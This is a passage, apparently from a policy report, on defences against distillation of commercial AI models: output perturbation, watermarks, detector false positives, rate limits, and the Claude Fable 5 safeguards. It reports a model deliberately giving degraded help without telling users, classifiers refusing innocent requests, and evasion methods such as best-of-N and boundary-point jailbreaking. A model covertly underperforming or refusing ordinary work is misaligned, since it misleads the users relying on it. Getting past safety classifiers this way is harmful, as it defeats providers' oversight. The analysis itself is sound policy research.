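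Both methods need careful adjustment. When Allouah and colleagues replaced the 3-billion-parameter proxy with a 1.5-billion-parameter one and left λ unchanged, antidistillation sampling cut the teacher's accuracy to 21%. At about half the strength, accuracy returned to 82%. Product of experts was less sensitive, and the teacher scored 78% without any adjustment.

### Rewriting finished answers

In another approach, the teacher answers normally and a second model rewrites its answers. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, automated the search for the rewriting instruction that would most damage a student's training. One model proposed instructions, the researchers trained proxy students on the rewritten answers, and the proposing model used the results to suggest better instructions.

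On GSM8K, the best instruction cut one student's accuracy from 57.7% to 8.6% and another's from 74.9% to 13.6%. The teacher's accuracy rose by almost three points because the rewriting model corrected some of the teacher's mistakes. In the same comparison, antidistillation sampling lowered the teacher's accuracy by 25 points and reduced the students' accuracy less than the instruction did.

However, when Allouah and colleagues examined the rewritten GSM8K answers that the researchers had released, they found that the median length had fallen from 240 words to 2. Nearly 72% had five words or fewer. Rewriting had mostly deleted the explanation, and the accuracy test did not detect this because it checked only the final answer. A customer who wanted to know why 21 is the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 might receive little more than the number.

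Ma and colleagues report that paraphrasing the rewritten answers did not help the distiller, but paraphrasing cannot restore missing reasoning. A distiller would do better to have another model reconstruct it.

### Nine simple changes compared

*DistillGuard* compares changes that a provider could make to any finished answer. The teacher answered 10,000 prompts, of which 3,000 were about mathematics, 3,000 about programming and 4,000 about other tasks. The study then applied nine defences to the same answers, trained a student on each version and tested all the students. It also measured how the defences affected the answers that customers would receive. The table shows the undefended answers and four of the defences:

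| Change to the answers | Student, mathematics | Student, programming | Student, conversation (out of 10) | Teacher's answers, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | 78.4% |
| Strongest paraphrase | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 72.2% |
| 30% deliberately wrong | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 60.0% |
| Working removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 12.6% |
| Cut off after 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 68.2% |

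Paraphrasing made the answers customers received somewhat less accurate and had no effect on the student model. Giving deliberately wrong answers made the student slightly worse at conversation, but it also gave customers far more wrong answers. No defence reduced the student's programming score by more than about three points.

The mathematics results are less informative than they look, since this student gained nothing in mathematics even from the undefended answers. Removing the working lowered the teacher's score from 78.4% to 12.6%, although deleting it after the teacher has finished should not make a correct answer wrong. The deletion probably also removed or damaged many final answers, so bad training data may explain part of the student's decline.

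### Distillers who adapt

In almost all these tests, the distiller asked each question once and trained on whatever came back. Libon and colleagues instead varied the interface and let the query budget Q (total requests) exceed the data budget D (distinct prompts). The two need separate limits because writing good new prompts takes work, while repeating an old one takes only another request.

They repeated the original GSM8K test of antidistillation sampling with the same models and 5,231 questions, using only settings at which the teacher still solved at least 70% of the problems. A simple clean-up of repetitive text was enough to lift the student above its pre-distillation score at every setting. With twice as many requests as questions, the distiller could also retry questions that the teacher had got wrong. At the three weakest settings, the student then did almost as well as one trained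 on unaltered answers.

Some APIs let a customer write the beginning of the model's answer. This makes the rest more predictable, so the tilt can change the text in fewer places. Using this option raised the student's accuracy by about five more points, and combining it with extra requests brought the student close to full recovery at all the settings. Anthropic dropped the option with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

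How many requests should a fair test allow? Libon and colleagues argue that the number should depend on how much the defence inconveniences honest customers. If altered answers are wrong more often, a customer who needs a correct one has to ask again. A distiller can do the same, so the test should allow it as many requests per question as an honest customer would need. They call the total the matched-utility budget. If every attempt had the same independent chance a of being correct, a customer would need 1/a attempts on average, and the budget would be

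Q = D / a

For 5,231 questions, this gives about 5,800 requests when the teacher is right 90% of the time, and about 7,500 when it is right 70% of the time. A stronger defence therefore justifies a larger budget for the distiller. The true average is higher because the altered teacher needs many attempts on some hard questions. With a budget based on the retries the teacher actually needed, the student recovered almost completely even at the stronger settings.

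The argument holds only if honest customers can recognise a wrong answer, which is realistic for school mathematics and for code with tests, but less so for legal advice. It also holds only if the provider alters everyone's answers.

Allouah and colleagues tested a distiller who asks no additional questions at all. Their passive student gives every saved answer equal weight in training. Their adaptive student gives more weight to answers that seem likely to improve it. The results on GSM8K were:

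| Defence | Teacher | Passive student | Adaptive student |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 57% | 57% |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% |
| Product of experts | 82% | 39% | 49% |

Antidistillation sampling looks good for the provider when tested against the passive student, because the distiller loses 23 points and the customers lose only 5. Against the adaptive student, both lose about 5 points. On MATH, the adaptive student recovered most of the loss under either defence.

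A distiller could combine this weighting with retries, so these figures are a lower limit on what it could recover. Most of the experiments also end after fine-tuning, and Javaheri and colleagues' results with summaries of reasoning suggest that reinforcement learning could remove much of the remaining difference. But all these students were small, and nearly all the tests involved mathematics, where a distiller can easily check answers. The defences might work better on tasks without a clear right answer, though hardly anyone has tested this.

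### Altering answers only for suspects

A provider could alter answers only for accounts that a detector has flagged, so that most customers still get normal answers. Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, propose giving flagged accounts answers that are mostly correct but written in one of four unhelpful styles. The model may digress into an irrelevant problem before returning to the question, follow a wrong approach before correcting itself, write rambling notes, or use dense jargon.

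They produce each style by adding a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal activations while it writes. To calculate these numbers, they had the model answer 200 problems both normally and in the chosen style, and averaged the difference in its activations. The method needs no proxy student and slows the model very little. The style changes at random from one request to the next, so that a distiller cannot easily learn to recognise it.

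Student accuracy on the two mathematics tests fell modestly, by about 6% to 12%, and the strongest student lost the least. When another language model rewrote the answers in a plain style, most of the protection disappeared, and some of the most disruptive styles became easier to learn from.

The method also depends heavily on the detector. When only half of the answers in the training data were altered, the student did about as well as without any defence, and the effect became pronounced only at 75%. The detector would therefore have to flag most of a distiller's accounts, even if there were thousands. Honest customers flagged by mistake would get wandering answers without knowing why, and Ngo and Chattopadhyay did not measure how much this would harm them. The method also raises the question of whether a provider should alter a customer's answers without notice.

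At least one provider has used deception against distillers. Libon and colleagues cite a March 2026 analysis by Alex Kim of leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Tool definitions tell a model which tools it can call and how, and the code could make Anthropic's API add invented ones to the hidden instructions in Claude Code sessions. This was presumably meant to contaminate the records of tool use that distillers collect, since a student model trained on them might learn about tools that do not exist. Libon and colleagues class this as output perturbation but do not measure how well it works.

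### How a watermark gets into a student

If a provider cannot stop a student from learning, it may still be able to show where the student learned. Most research on this builds on a text watermark that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023. It works in three steps:

1. Before the model writes a token, the software combines a secret key with the last few tokens and uses the result to select part of the vocabulary, for example half. These tokens form the green list, which changes as the text goes on.
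2. The software adds a fixed amount, δ (delta), to the raw scores of all green tokens. If they had 50% of the probability between them and δ is 1, their share rises to 73%.
3. To test a text, the provider uses the key to reconstruct the lists and counts the green tokens.

In 200 tokens of unwatermarked text, about 100 would be green. The chance of finding 130 or more is below 1 in 50,000, so a count that high is strong evidence of the watermark. A reader without the key sees nothing unusual, although a large δ makes the writing worse.

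A student that trains on enough watermarked text picks up a weak preference for the same green tokens, because the same few preceding tokens always produce the same green list. Tom Sander and colleagues called this effect radioactivity in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), and found that a provider could tell with high confidence that a model had been fine-tuned on watermarked text. Without a watermark, this kind of training was difficult to detect in realistic conditions.

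The watermark can be detected in a student model even when only a small share of the student's fine-tuning data carried it. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports a p-value of 10⁻⁵ when no more than 5% of the data was watermarked. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the student had never trained on watermarked text. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) cites p-values below 10⁻³⁰, even when the test prompts did not appear in the training data.

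These results depend on specialised tests, because the trace in a student is usually too weak to show up in a few of its answers. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, give a simple upper limit on the p-value. The provider shows the student n different passages and measures the average probability g that its next token is green. If the green list contains a share γ of the vocabulary (this γ has nothing to do with the one in product of experts), then

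p = exp(−2n(g − γ)²)

Suppose γ is 50% and the student picks green tokens 52% of the time. With 1,000 passages, p is 0.45, which is no evidence, but with 10,000 it is about 0.0003. If the student's weights are public, the provider can read the probabilities directly. Otherwise it has to sample one token per passage, which gives a noisier result.

### Marks that students learn more easily

The ordinary watermark promotes all green tokens equally, including many that make no sense in context. Xu and colleagues' method, antidistillation fingerprinting, uses a proxy student to concentrate on the tokens from which a student would learn the preference most efficiently. It changes the score of each token by an amount proportional to

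q × (1 − L) for a green token, and −q × L for any other

where q is the probability that the proxy gives to the token and L is the total probability it gives to green tokens. If L is 0.6, a green token with a q of 0.3 gets +0.12, while an unlikely green token with a q of 0.001 gets only +0.0004. The implausible words stay implausible.

On GSM8K, this lowered the p-value from 0.09 to 0.01 at the same teacher accuracy. It also did better than the ordinary watermark on dialogue and programming. But a p-value of 0.01 is weak evidence for a public accusation, since one in a hundred innocent models could produce it by chance. For stronger evidence, a provider would have to test more passages or use a stronger watermark, which would lower output quality.

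Ma and colleagues plant something more specific. Their rewriting model inserts a secret association between a trigger and a target into 10% of the answers. The provider later gives a suspected student the trigger and checks whether it responds with the target. They compared this with four other marks on three students, using 20 test questions each time:

| Method | Teacher accuracy | Marked students detected | False alarms on unmarked models |
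|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing words with synonyms | 88.8% | 100% | 99–100% |
| Hidden wave pattern in the probabilities | 69.0% | 4–8% | 7–16% |
| Green-list watermark | 71.2% | 0–88% | 0–1% |
| Inserting a fixed message | 88.8% | 52–100% | 0–2% |
| Secret association | 91.0% | 99–100% | 0–2% |

The synonym method detects every copy only because it flags almost every model. The green-list watermark went undetected in two of the three student models, although other studies found very small p-values. One likely reason is that 20 questions yield too little text to detect a weak statistical preference.

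The secret association stayed detectable after attempts to filter or paraphrase it away, and those attempts made the students worse at mathematics. However, the researchers assumed that the distiller had only one source and did not know what to look for. The false alarm rates come from 100 trials on each of only three models. Those three rarely gave the target by chance, but that is little evidence of the rate among the many unrelated models a provider might test.

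A mark can reach students that are never trained on the teacher's text. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), the teacher only scored students' answers, slightly favouring certain forms of answer and ways of solving a problem. The students learned these preferences, and a test could detect them afterwards. This matters because distillers also use models as graders for reinforcement learning. The mark was still detectable after further training, though deliberate attempts to remove it weakened it more.

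### What a positive test proves

A very small p-value means a model's choices match the provider's secret key far better than chance would explain. If the key has stayed secret, the model almost certainly learned from watermarked material. The p-value threshold must account for the number of models tested. A provider that checks 1,000 models that never learned from watermarked material should expect up to 10 false alarms at a threshold of 0.01. A threshold of 10⁻⁵ reduces the expected number of false alarms to at most 0.01.

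The test does not identify who collected the answers. The developer may have run an extraction campaign, bought conversations from a reseller or gathered web pages where other people had posted the model's answers. It may also have trained on marked outputs from another student model. Xu and colleagues also mention research on spoofing, in which someone imitates a watermark so that other text seems to come from the provider. A provider would still need evidence from accounts, payments or documents to show that a developer broke the terms of use.

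A watermark does not measure how much skill the student model gained from the teacher. It can be clearly detectable when only 5% of the fine-tuning data came from the teacher, and that data may have contributed little. A developer may also have trained on the teacher's answers even if a test finds no watermark, because it may have rewritten the answers or collected them before the provider introduced the watermark.

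Even so, a watermark could improve on the evidence in disputes like the one over Kimi K3, where outsiders had to rely on similar wording and the model's tendency to call itself Claude. Neither kind of evidence has a known false alarm rate. K3's weights are public, so Anthropic could run the more precise form of the test if the answers Moonshot collected were watermarked. *Radioactive Feedback* cites an Anthropic post, *How Claude's text watermark works*, but that post is from August 2026, a month after K3's release.

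## What safeguards cost legitimate heavy users

Watermarks have little effect on honest customers. Most other safeguards against distillation can slow down, weaken or stop legitimate work, especially when a customer sends many similar requests. Some affect everyone who uses the model, for example by hiding its reasoning. Others affect only customers whom a detector flags by mistake. The harm from these mistakes depends on how rare distillers are and on what the provider does after flagging a customer.

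### Customers who resemble distillers

Several kinds of customer regularly produce the signals that providers look for:

| Customer | What looks like extraction | What could clear them |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators running benchmarks | Thousands of test questions, spread evenly over a subject and asked several times each | The questions belong to a known test, and the traffic ends with it |
| Safety researchers | Hundreds of variants of one prompt, or attempts to obtain hidden reasoning | A project agreed with the provider in advance |
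| Businesses with one template | Millions of nearly identical requests at all hours | The documents in the requests are the company's own |
| Fleets of coding agents | Dozens of long sessions at once, day and night | Requests contain the results of earlier tool calls |
| Makers of permitted synthetic data | Broad sets of prompts whose answers all go into training | A contract or licence that allows it |
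| Resellers and app makers | Unrelated subjects and writing styles on one account | A separate code for each end user |

A single evaluation can involve more requests than a day of an extraction campaign. A benchmark with 2,000 questions, run five times at each of four settings, takes 40,000 requests, while Moonshot's relay to Claude averaged almost 30,000 a day. Evaluators also tend to test new models as soon as they come out, which is when MiniMax redirected its traffic.

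Safety researchers may have to send the same kinds of requests as attackers. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) describes best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets past the safeguards. Anyone who wants to measure how well a model resists this has to send the variations too.

Customers who make permitted synthetic data are the hardest to tell apart from distillers. A company that trains a spam filter under the exemption in OpenAI's 2025 agreement writes a broad set of prompts, saves the answers and trains on them, as a distiller would. The difference is the kind of model it trains, which the provider cannot see because the training happens on the company's own computers.

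Distillers can also imitate much of the evidence in the right-hand column. They can invent codes for end users, and the requests that DeepSeek forwarded from its customers' coding tools would have contained real tool results. Contracts, verified identities and prior arrangements are harder to fake because they don't come from the traffic.

### Why most alarms can be wrong

Suppose 1,000 of a provider's million accounts are extracting the model's capabilities, and a test catches all of them. If the test also flags 0.3% of innocent accounts, that adds 2,997 false positives, and only about one in four flagged accounts is extracting. If it flags 14.2% of innocent accounts, that adds 141,858 false positives, and fewer than one in a hundred flagged accounts is extracting.

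These numbers are illustrative. The two rates are for Liu and colleagues' detector and an older competing detector, but they are measured per traffic window, not per account. The 1,000 extracting accounts are an assumption.

The general formula is

share of alarms that are right = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of accounts that are extracting, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate, both per account. When distillers are rare, f matters far more than t. If one account in a thousand is extracting and the test catches them all, f has to fall to about 0.1% before half the alarms are right, and to about 0.011% before nine in ten are.

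False-alarm rates per request, per window and per account are not interchangeable. If a customer fills one window a day and each window has an independent 0.3% chance of a false alarm, the customer has about a two-in-three chance of at least one false alarm within a year. A rate per request can be misleading in the same way. If a filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of requests, a coding agent that needs 500 requests for a task has a 39% chance of at least one block.

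In practice the errors will be correlated. A detector that misclassifies a customer's work as extraction one day will probably do so again the next, because the customer is still doing the same work. A few customers would therefore face such a test constantly, like the group running mathematics problems in Khilar's simulation, while most would never notice it.

A second check helps a lot if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the provider examines the 3,997 flagged accounts for shared payment cards and similar links, and this check catches 90% of the distillers but wrongly confirms 5% of the innocent accounts. That leaves 900 distillers and about 150 innocent accounts, so about six in seven of the remaining accounts are distillers. A second test of the same prompts would help less because it would probably misclassify many of the same customers.

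### Limits on use and identity checks

The mildest response to an alarm is a rate limit, which caps the requests or tokens a customer can use per minute or per day. The customer still gets every answer, only later. But a per-account limit can hurt an honest customer more than a distiller. With a limit of 1,000 requests a day, a company that wants summaries of 200,000 contracts needs 200 days, while a distiller with 20,000 accounts can collect 200,000 answers in one day by sending ten requests from each. The provider can remove this advantage by limiting a cluster of linked accounts as a whole, if it has linked the right ones.

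A usage cap limits total usage over a longer period, such as a month. The Tribune reports that Anthropic caps usage for persistent abusers. This limits what a distiller can take from a suspicious account while the provider investigates. But a cap high enough for a busy company also allows a small distillation project, since Muennighoff and colleagues needed only 1,000 examples to improve their student model's mathematics. A customer flagged by mistake is worse off than under a rate limit, because work stops until the next period begins or someone lifts the cap.

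In February, Anthropic tightened its identity checks for customers in education, security research and start-ups, groups that include many people a provider would want to keep. A student or a two-person company may struggle to produce documents that a large firm has on file, and people with good reasons to use a pseudonym may give up rather than prove who they are.

An honest customer usually has to pass an identity check only once, while a distiller has to pass one for every replacement account. If a false identity that passes the check costs $50 instead of $5 (both invented prices), a pool of 20,000 accounts costs $1 million instead of $100,000. Identity checks are therefore one of the better-targeted safeguards, though they do much less against stolen keys.

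### Charges for blocked requests

Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests since September 24, even when Claude produced no answer. According to KultureGeek, it charges only for requests blocked by filters whose error rate it puts below 0.1%.

If a blocked request costs as much as a successful one, a distiller who gets through one time in ten pays ten times the normal price for each answer. If the safeguard wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate requests, an honest customer pays about 0.1% more per answer on average. For most customers, the missing answers will matter more than the extra charge.

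The average again hides the effect on customers with unusual work. If a filter blocks 20% of someone's legitimate requests but they are still charged for them, they pay 25% more for each answer they get and go without the rest. Clubic criticises the policy of charging for blocked requests because legitimate users pay too. Refunding users whose complaints succeed would deal with that objection cheaply.

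Charging also does little to deter someone who is still looking for a method that works. At an assumed price of five cents per request, the 12,000 extraction techniques that one company tried on Claude would have cost $600. The charges matter more once a distiller starts collecting answers in bulk and many of its requests fail.

In 2022, Adam Dziedzic and colleagues proposed that an API should require a customer's computer to solve a puzzle before it receives an answer. The puzzles became harder as the customer's queries revealed more about the model, which the researchers measured with tools from differential privacy. In their experiments with classifiers, this increased the computation needed to copy a model by up to 100 times, and the computation needed for ordinary use by at most about two times. But an evaluator whose questions cover a whole subject may also reveal a lot about a model,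 and would then get the hard puzzles too. A large language model's answers already cost far more to generate than a classifier's, so the puzzles would have to be very demanding to add much to a distiller's costs.

### Open refusals

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, it added classifiers for suspected distillation, as well as for hacking, biology and chemistry. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its apps pass a flagged request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and tell the user. The API blocks the request and returns the category of refusal, unless the customer has chosen automatic fallback to another model. A distiller whose request is flagged therefore gets either no answer or one from a weaker model.

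An honest customer loses the same thing but knows what happened, so they can reword the request, use another model or complain. An evaluator can also discard the affected answers, which might otherwise make a benchmark score for Fable 5 partly reflect Opus 4.8's performance.

The classifiers flagged some plainly innocent requests. Anthropic had prioritized robustness and coverage to release the model sooner, and planned to make the classifiers more precise afterwards. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade. Another user described being told that a request for help with a debugging tool was a cybersecurity violation, then getting the help in a new chat. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher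 who had joined Anthropic the month before, thought the safeguards triggered too easily at launch.

None of these cases involved the distillation classifier. The closest documented example is OpenAI's 2024 warning to a user who thought the words "reasoning trace" had triggered it. But the cases show how false refusals affect users. Someone in a chat window can start again in a minute, but a coding agent may stop halfway through an overnight job unless its developer has written code to handle refusals, and nobody may notice until morning.

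Open refusals also show a distiller which requests the safeguards block. The post *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* cites a method from the UK AI Security Institute called boundary-point jailbreaking, which gradually improves a prompt by checking whether a classifier flags each version. Legitimate customers need the same information to understand what went wrong, so a provider cannot easily withhold it from distillers alone.

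### Degrading answers without notice

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that providers "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillation attempts, so that campaigns gain less from the answers. The main argument for doing this secretly is that distillers adapt to open refusals, for example by switching to another access route. A somewhat worse answer gives them no clear signal to switch, and less feedback to anyone searching for a prompt that works.

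Anthropic tried secret degradation with Fable 5, though not against distillation. If a classifier flagged a request as concerning the development of frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train one, Claude would deliberately give less effective help without telling the user. Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* reproduces the original wording, which contrasts this with suspected distillation, where users were notified. Anthropic disclosed the policy in the 319-page system card but not in the launch announcement. Even users who found it could not tell whether the limits had affected their own answers.

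Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic expected its limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the limits would have affected at least 30% of their requests. They probably sent more than average, which would lower the percentage, but the limits could still have affected a substantial part of some organisations' work.

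Researchers and developers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who has led work on open models, said losing access in this way was "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and switched to open fallback. Goldman reports that it also warned users they might see more false positives.

Anthropic's explanation was that hidden safeguards can target requests more narrowly. LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash* quotes the company as saying that the hidden safeguards had allowed it to release the model quickly "with very few false positives". This is plausible, because people who can see when a filter stops them will look for ways around it, and the provider then has to make the filter broader. Hidden safeguards may therefore affect fewer honest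 customers, but they do more harm to each of them.

An honest customer will rarely notice secret degradation. After Anthropic's change of policy, someone who was using Fable to check the mathematics in a machine learning paper received a notice that Opus 4.8 had taken over. In a comment on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, they wrote that the work was so good they would not have known without the notice. If a competent user can miss a change of model, they will probably also miss a small reduction in quality.

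The customer may then act on the answer. A company could spend weeks on a deliberately inferior design, and an evaluator could publish a score that was too low. Neither has any reason to appeal, so the provider also learns less about its false positives. Even customers who receive normal answers may start to doubt them. The post's author wrote that friends who work on AI safety could not tell whether their research would trigger the limits and were very hesitant to use Fable.

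Distillers have better ways of finding out. The NSA, CISA and FBI report that the Chinese companies use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" to detect countermeasures. A distiller with thousands of accounts can also send the same questions from several of them and compare the answers. One commenter on the post predicted that Chinese companies would recognise degraded answers within a few hours. Another doubted this, because someone who has never seen the model's best work on a subject has nothing to compare the degraded answers with. That argument is good when a provider degrades a subject for everyone, as Anthropic did, but weaker for distillation, where only suspected accounts would get altered answers and the distiller's other accounts would still get normal ones.

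In the example with a million accounts, a provider that secretly degraded its answers to every flagged account would affect three honest customers for each distiller. The honest customers could neither detect the change nor appeal, while the distiller might detect it and use retries or selective training to recover much of what it had lost. A statistical alarm alone is therefore too weak a reason to degrade answers secretly. The case is stronger when payment records or technical evidence have tied an account to a distillation campaign, and when the altered answers remain correct but are less useful for training a student model. A provider could also state in its terms that it may alter answers, keep a record of each one it alters, and tell the customer once an investigation has ended. In February, Anthropic said it was developing ways to make outputs less useful for distillation "without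 degrading the experience for legitimate customers", but methods tested so far have rarely managed that.

### Bans and the revenue they cost

A ban is the harshest response for an honest customer, but it can be a small loss for a distiller. A proxy network with 20,000 accounts loses 0.005% of them with each ban. An honest company usually has one account, so a ban ends all its access to the model and disables any product that depends on it. If the company resells access or runs an app, its customers are cut off too.

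Anthropic's false positive rate of under 0.1% is for its extraction classifier, not its bans, so it does not show how many banned accounts belonged to honest customers. Mistakes matter more when a provider bans whole clusters of accounts, because one mistaken link can affect an entire company. But cluster bans also hurt distillers more than bans on single accounts, so providers have good reason to use them when the evidence is strong.

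Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic. At an assumed average price of $5 per million tokens, each trillion tokens would be worth $5 million. The real price depends on the model and the mix of input and output tokens.

The lost revenue is a cost to the provider and does not include what wrongly blocked customers lost. Some of the refused traffic was probably legitimate, since proxy networks also carry ordinary customers' requests. The prospect of losing revenue also gives a provider a financial reason to be lenient with large customers, which could partly offset its incentive to ban too readily.

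### Hidden reasoning and changes to the API

Hiding a model's reasoning makes debugging harder even for customers who aren't under suspicion. If a developer's agent deletes the wrong file, the developer can see the command but not the misunderstanding behind it. A summary of the reasoning may help, but Panfilov and colleagues found that it can describe an approach the model never took. The developer then has to find the cause by changing the prompt and running the task again, which takes time and tokens.

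Hiding a model's reasoning also deprives researchers of material. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that Google probably hid the reasoning of its Gemini models for fear of distillation, although prominent early research had built on that reasoning. The *s1* experiment, for example, would be harder to repeat with a current commercial model.

KultureGeek and Clubic both report that some developers also had to change their software to comply with Anthropic's new restrictions, which tie reasoning to its source. For example, a program that shortens old conversations to save money may have edited the parts that Anthropic no longer lets new accounts change. This work is modest and mostly done once, unlike dealing with a false alarm that recurs with every batch of work.

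### Monitoring and promises not to keep data

Many companies will use an AI model only under zero data retention, because their requests contain medical records, details of unreleased products or clients' secrets. But a provider has to compare requests over time to find an extraction campaign whose individual requests look harmless.

Anthropic chose monitoring when it released Fable 5. Since June 9, it has required conversations with its most capable class of models to be kept for 30 days, including when customers use them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic says some attacks "only become visible across multiple requests". Its examples are jailbreaking, espionage and data extortion, but the same reasoning applies to distillation. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of reviewers can read them in certain cases, for example when an automated system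 flags something, and every access is recorded in a log the reviewers cannot alter.

Despite those precautions, Microsoft temporarily stopped its employees from using Fable 5. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic can keep flagged material for up to two years. Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* describes the concern that an investigation could expose customer data or company secrets to a rival. A false positive can therefore harm even customers who are never blocked, because the provider may keep their confidential data much longer and let a person read it.

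Anthropic later worked with more than 100 customers on an alternative. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announces a system that stores the monitoring data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, customers can also manage the encryption keys themselves and have only automated systems review the data. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but customers who store the data themselves pay their cloud company for storage and transfers. Eligible customers could use Fable without data retention until the system was ready for them.

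This arrangement should reduce the privacy problem for a bank or hospital. It may be less suited to finding distillers, since that requires comparing thousands of accounts, which separate storage makes harder. But a distiller with throwaway accounts is unlikely to qualify, because the arrangement is meant for large, known companies. The main remaining risk would be a distiller using a key stolen from one of those companies. People at small firms and universities may also have to accept more monitoring than a bank does, because the provider knows less about them.

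### Research that never starts

Terms of use can discourage research that no filter blocks. Anthropic's consumer terms forbid customers to develop competing products or services, and give training AI models as an example. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that this could cover any kind of AI research. The clause could also be read more narrowly, as covering only models that compete with Claude, but a researcher may not know which reading Anthropic would choose. One commenter joked about hiding from Anthropic that Claude Code had been helping them fine-tune a Llama model.

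In its system card, Anthropic wrote that its classifiers for frontier development should not affect the vast majority of AI research. But the boundary is hard to draw, because someone who studies how to make a model safer during the first stage of training may need the same software as someone building a rival to Claude. A large company can ask its lawyers or take the risk, while a doctoral student is more likely to choose another topic or a weaker model.

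Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, raised a different objection, that Anthropic would increase its lead and its power by limiting others while using its best model for its own research. Restrictions on distillation have a similar effect when they make it harder for outsiders to study a model, although stopping a rival from copying a model is a narrower aim than withholding help with AI research.

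### Remedies for wrongly flagged customers

The best-supported remedy is to check flagged exchanges again before acting on them. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) reports that Anthropic's two-stage filter against weapons-related requests sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage and refuses 0.05%, down from 0.38% under an earlier system. The second stage clears about 99 of every 100 exchanges that the first has flagged. A distillation filter may not do as well, because even a better classifier cannot separate legitimate requests from distillation requests if the two look the same.

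With verified access, a provider uses information about customers that their traffic doesn't show. Anthropic gives a small number of vetted partners access to Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer restrictions, and has announced a similar programme for biologists. These programmes show that a provider can make exceptions without removing a safeguard for everyone. A provider could ask heavy users what they plan to do with the answers, how many requests they expect to send and when the work will end. It would then expect an evaluator's sudden 40,000 requests. But a verified account would be valuable to a thief, so the provider would still have to notice if its use changed. And if only large institutions can pass the vetting, independent researchers will still face the same false alarms.

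Research exemptions can help providers too. OpenAI, for example, gave Carlini and colleagues permission to extract part of its models, and changed its API because of what they found. A formal exemption could specify which models a researcher may attack, how many requests they may send and what they must do with the outputs. It would also protect a researcher from losing their account mid-project, without allowing them to train a commercial model on the results.

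Customers can challenge a restriction only if they know about it. Understanding AI found that Fable soon gave a normal answer to the question about protein. A complaint may not have led to the correction, but the downgrade was disclosed, so users could at least complain. The refusal categories in Anthropic's API are a useful start. For a flagged account, the provider could also say which period of use triggered the flag and what evidence would resolve it, without revealing the exact threshold or signals. Some details would still help distillers, who can appeal too, so the provider may have to ask for proof of identity before explaining more.

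A provider could slow an account down, rather than close it, while it considers an appeal. An honest customer could then keep its product running, and a distiller would get only a limited number of additional answers. The provider could still ban accounts without warning when it had independent evidence of a distillation campaign.

The number of false alarms determines whether people can review appeals. If each of the 3,997 flagged accounts in the earlier example took half an hour to review, the work would take about 2,000 hours, or one person's working year. With the less accurate test, it would take more than 71,000 hours and require around 40 people. The provider would then be tempted to automate the appeals, perhaps with a model that makes the same mistakes as the detector. Publishing separate false positive rates for evaluators, coding agents and other heavy users, rather than only a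 single average of under 0.1%, would show which groups are wrongly flagged most often.

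## Cooperation between providers, contracts and law

In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused Chinese AI companies of deliberately spreading their distillation over several providers and access routes, so that nobody watching only one of them could detect a campaign. Using several providers also lets a distiller copy what each American model does best. Providers can respond by comparing what they observe, but competition and privacy law limit what they feel free to share. Under existing law, providers have a good claim for breach of contract and weaker claims for theft, but all of these are hard to enforce in China.

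### What each company can see

CNAS sorts the evidence into four kinds: what a request asks for, who sends it, where it comes from and how the sender behaves over time. A developer sees all four on its own API. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, Amazon sees them, and Anthropic may see little or nothing, because Amazon promises customers not to share their inputs and outputs with model developers. (Anthropic's 30-day retention rule, which came a week after the CNAS paper, may have narrowed this gap for its most capable models.)

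Cloud companies also have less reason to look for theft, because they earn money from many developers' models, including those of DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, and don't depend on any one model staying ahead. An aggregator such as OpenRouter knows which customer sent each request but has no obligation to tell the developer.

Suppose a distiller generates 9,000 requests a day from one template and splits them evenly among two developers' APIs and a cloud company, using 500 accounts at each. Each account sends six requests a day, and each company sees 3,000 in total, which could come from a medium-sized customer. If the three companies compare templates, they will find the same one. If one company has already used payment records to tie its 500 accounts to a distiller, the other two learn that they are probably dealing with a distiller too, which may be more useful to them than knowing the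 combined number of requests.

A provider can also warn another before a campaign reaches it. If Anthropic had noticed in time that Zhipu was switching from Claude Fable 5 to another American company's model, it could have told that company which templates and addresses to expect.

### What providers exchange

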